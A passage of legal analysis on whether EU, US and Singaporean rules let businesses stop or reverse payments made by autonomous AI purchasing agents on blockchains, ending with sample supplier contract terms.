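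A system's output can be a recommendation or a decision, and an employee can reverse a decision to pay until the wallet signs. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to be able to reverse the payment itself. A provider could argue that being able to reject the tool call satisfies the rule, and on a ledger that may be the only kind of reversal it can promise. The argument is weak for a system that signs immediately, because nobody has a chance to override the decision.

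The safe-state requirement is also hard to meet, because stopping an agent doesn't close its loans or cancel its token approvals. The article could reasonably be read to require the provider to deal with both as part of the stop procedure, but it doesn't mention either.

Most payment agents fall outside the rule. The act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and migration, along with credit assessments of individuals. An agent that decides which people may borrow from a lending service would probably be high-risk. An agent that buys data for a company isn't on the list, even if it controls $200 million. The classification depends on what the system is for, so irreversible actions alone don't make an agent high-risk.

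The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the EU agreed in May to postpone them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

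Investment firms that trade by algorithm already have stricter duties. EU rules adopted in 2016 require them to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. This helps on an exchange where orders wait to be matched, but it doesn't reverse a completed trade. The rules also apply only to financial instruments such as shares, and many tokens don't qualify.

### Stopping smart contracts under the EU Data Act

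Article 36 of the EU Data Act requires a way to end or interrupt a smart contract safely, in particular to prevent further accidental transactions. It also requires protection against errors and manipulation, and records of past transactions and code.

Article 36 covers only smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Taylor Wessing explains that the duties fall on sellers of applications that use such contracts and on people who deploy them for others. The article might cover an escrow contract that releases a dataset when the purchasing agent pays, in which case the duty would fall on the contract's provider, not the buyer. It would not cover a lending pool, a pyramid scheme or an ordinary stablecoin transfer. It also does not reverse payments that have already gone through.

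The European Commission wants to delete even this limited rule. According to the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), the Commission argues that key terms are unclear and that the required stop mechanism is "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers".

That overstates the technical conflict, since many contracts on immutable public ledgers already have a function that lets somebody pause them. The requirement does conflict with fixed contracts that lack such a function, and with projects whose users don't want anyone to hold that power. Developers may also reasonably complain that they don't know how to prove compliance.

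Brando Benifei, who wrote the draft opinion, opposes deleting Article 36. He accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention but argues that removing all of it would leave a gap in minimum safeguards. His draft of 5 June isn't Parliament's final position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects negotiations to begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, probably in February. Article 36 remains law until a repeal takes effect.

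### Freezing stablecoins under the GENIUS Act

The US instead regulates the issuer of the token. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. They must also be able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy particular tokens or prevent their transfer. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027.

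The act requires issuers to have a power that large issuers already use, so the purchasing company can expect the issuer of any compliant stablecoin to have it. But the act doesn't give the company a right to use that power. The company can report a mistake and ask the issuer to act, but the issuer only has to do so if a court or government agency orders it to. The order has to identify the tokens or accounts, and it may come too late.

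The act is especially poorly suited to honest mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, nobody has committed a crime, and the transaction may be lawful. The company would first have to persuade a court that the supplier owes it the money. The act also sets no deadline for investigating errors and doesn't provide the provisional refunds that bank customers can get.

### Official guidance on agents

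The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, addresses irreversible actions more directly than these laws do. It treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk and recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

The framework lets the organisation that uses the purchasing agent set the threshold for approval. An employee therefore doesn't have to approve all 400 of the agent's daily payments, even though the recommendation, followed literally, would require it.

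US financial guidance is less specific. In its 2026 regulatory report, FINRA, which supervises brokers, warned that an autonomous agent with a badly designed goal could harm investors and told firms to establish supervision. In June, a House committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission who is accountable when an agent makes a trading decision. The commission had not published a reply by the time Finder compared the platforms.

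None of these rules or recommendations gives a business a general right to reverse its agent's ledger payments, or sets a maximum amount or minimum delay for them. A business can create some of these protections by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated contracts, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

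The purchasing company's own supplier contract could contain terms such as these:

- An order above $500 binds the company only if an employee has signed it.
- The supplier must return a duplicate payment within five working days.
- Either side may cancel a sale at more than ten times the list price if it reports the error within 48 hours and nobody has used the goods.
- Refunds go only to an address that belongs to the company.
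- A named court decides disputes.

The contract should also say whether the written terms or the code prevails if they differ. Clifford Chance and Deutsche Bank's *The Convergence of AI and Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025) notes that the legal issues depend on whether a smart contract accompanies an ordinary written contract or stands alone. A seller the agent finds in a search will usually not have signed either kind of contract, so the company should keep its $200 daily limit on unlisted sellers.
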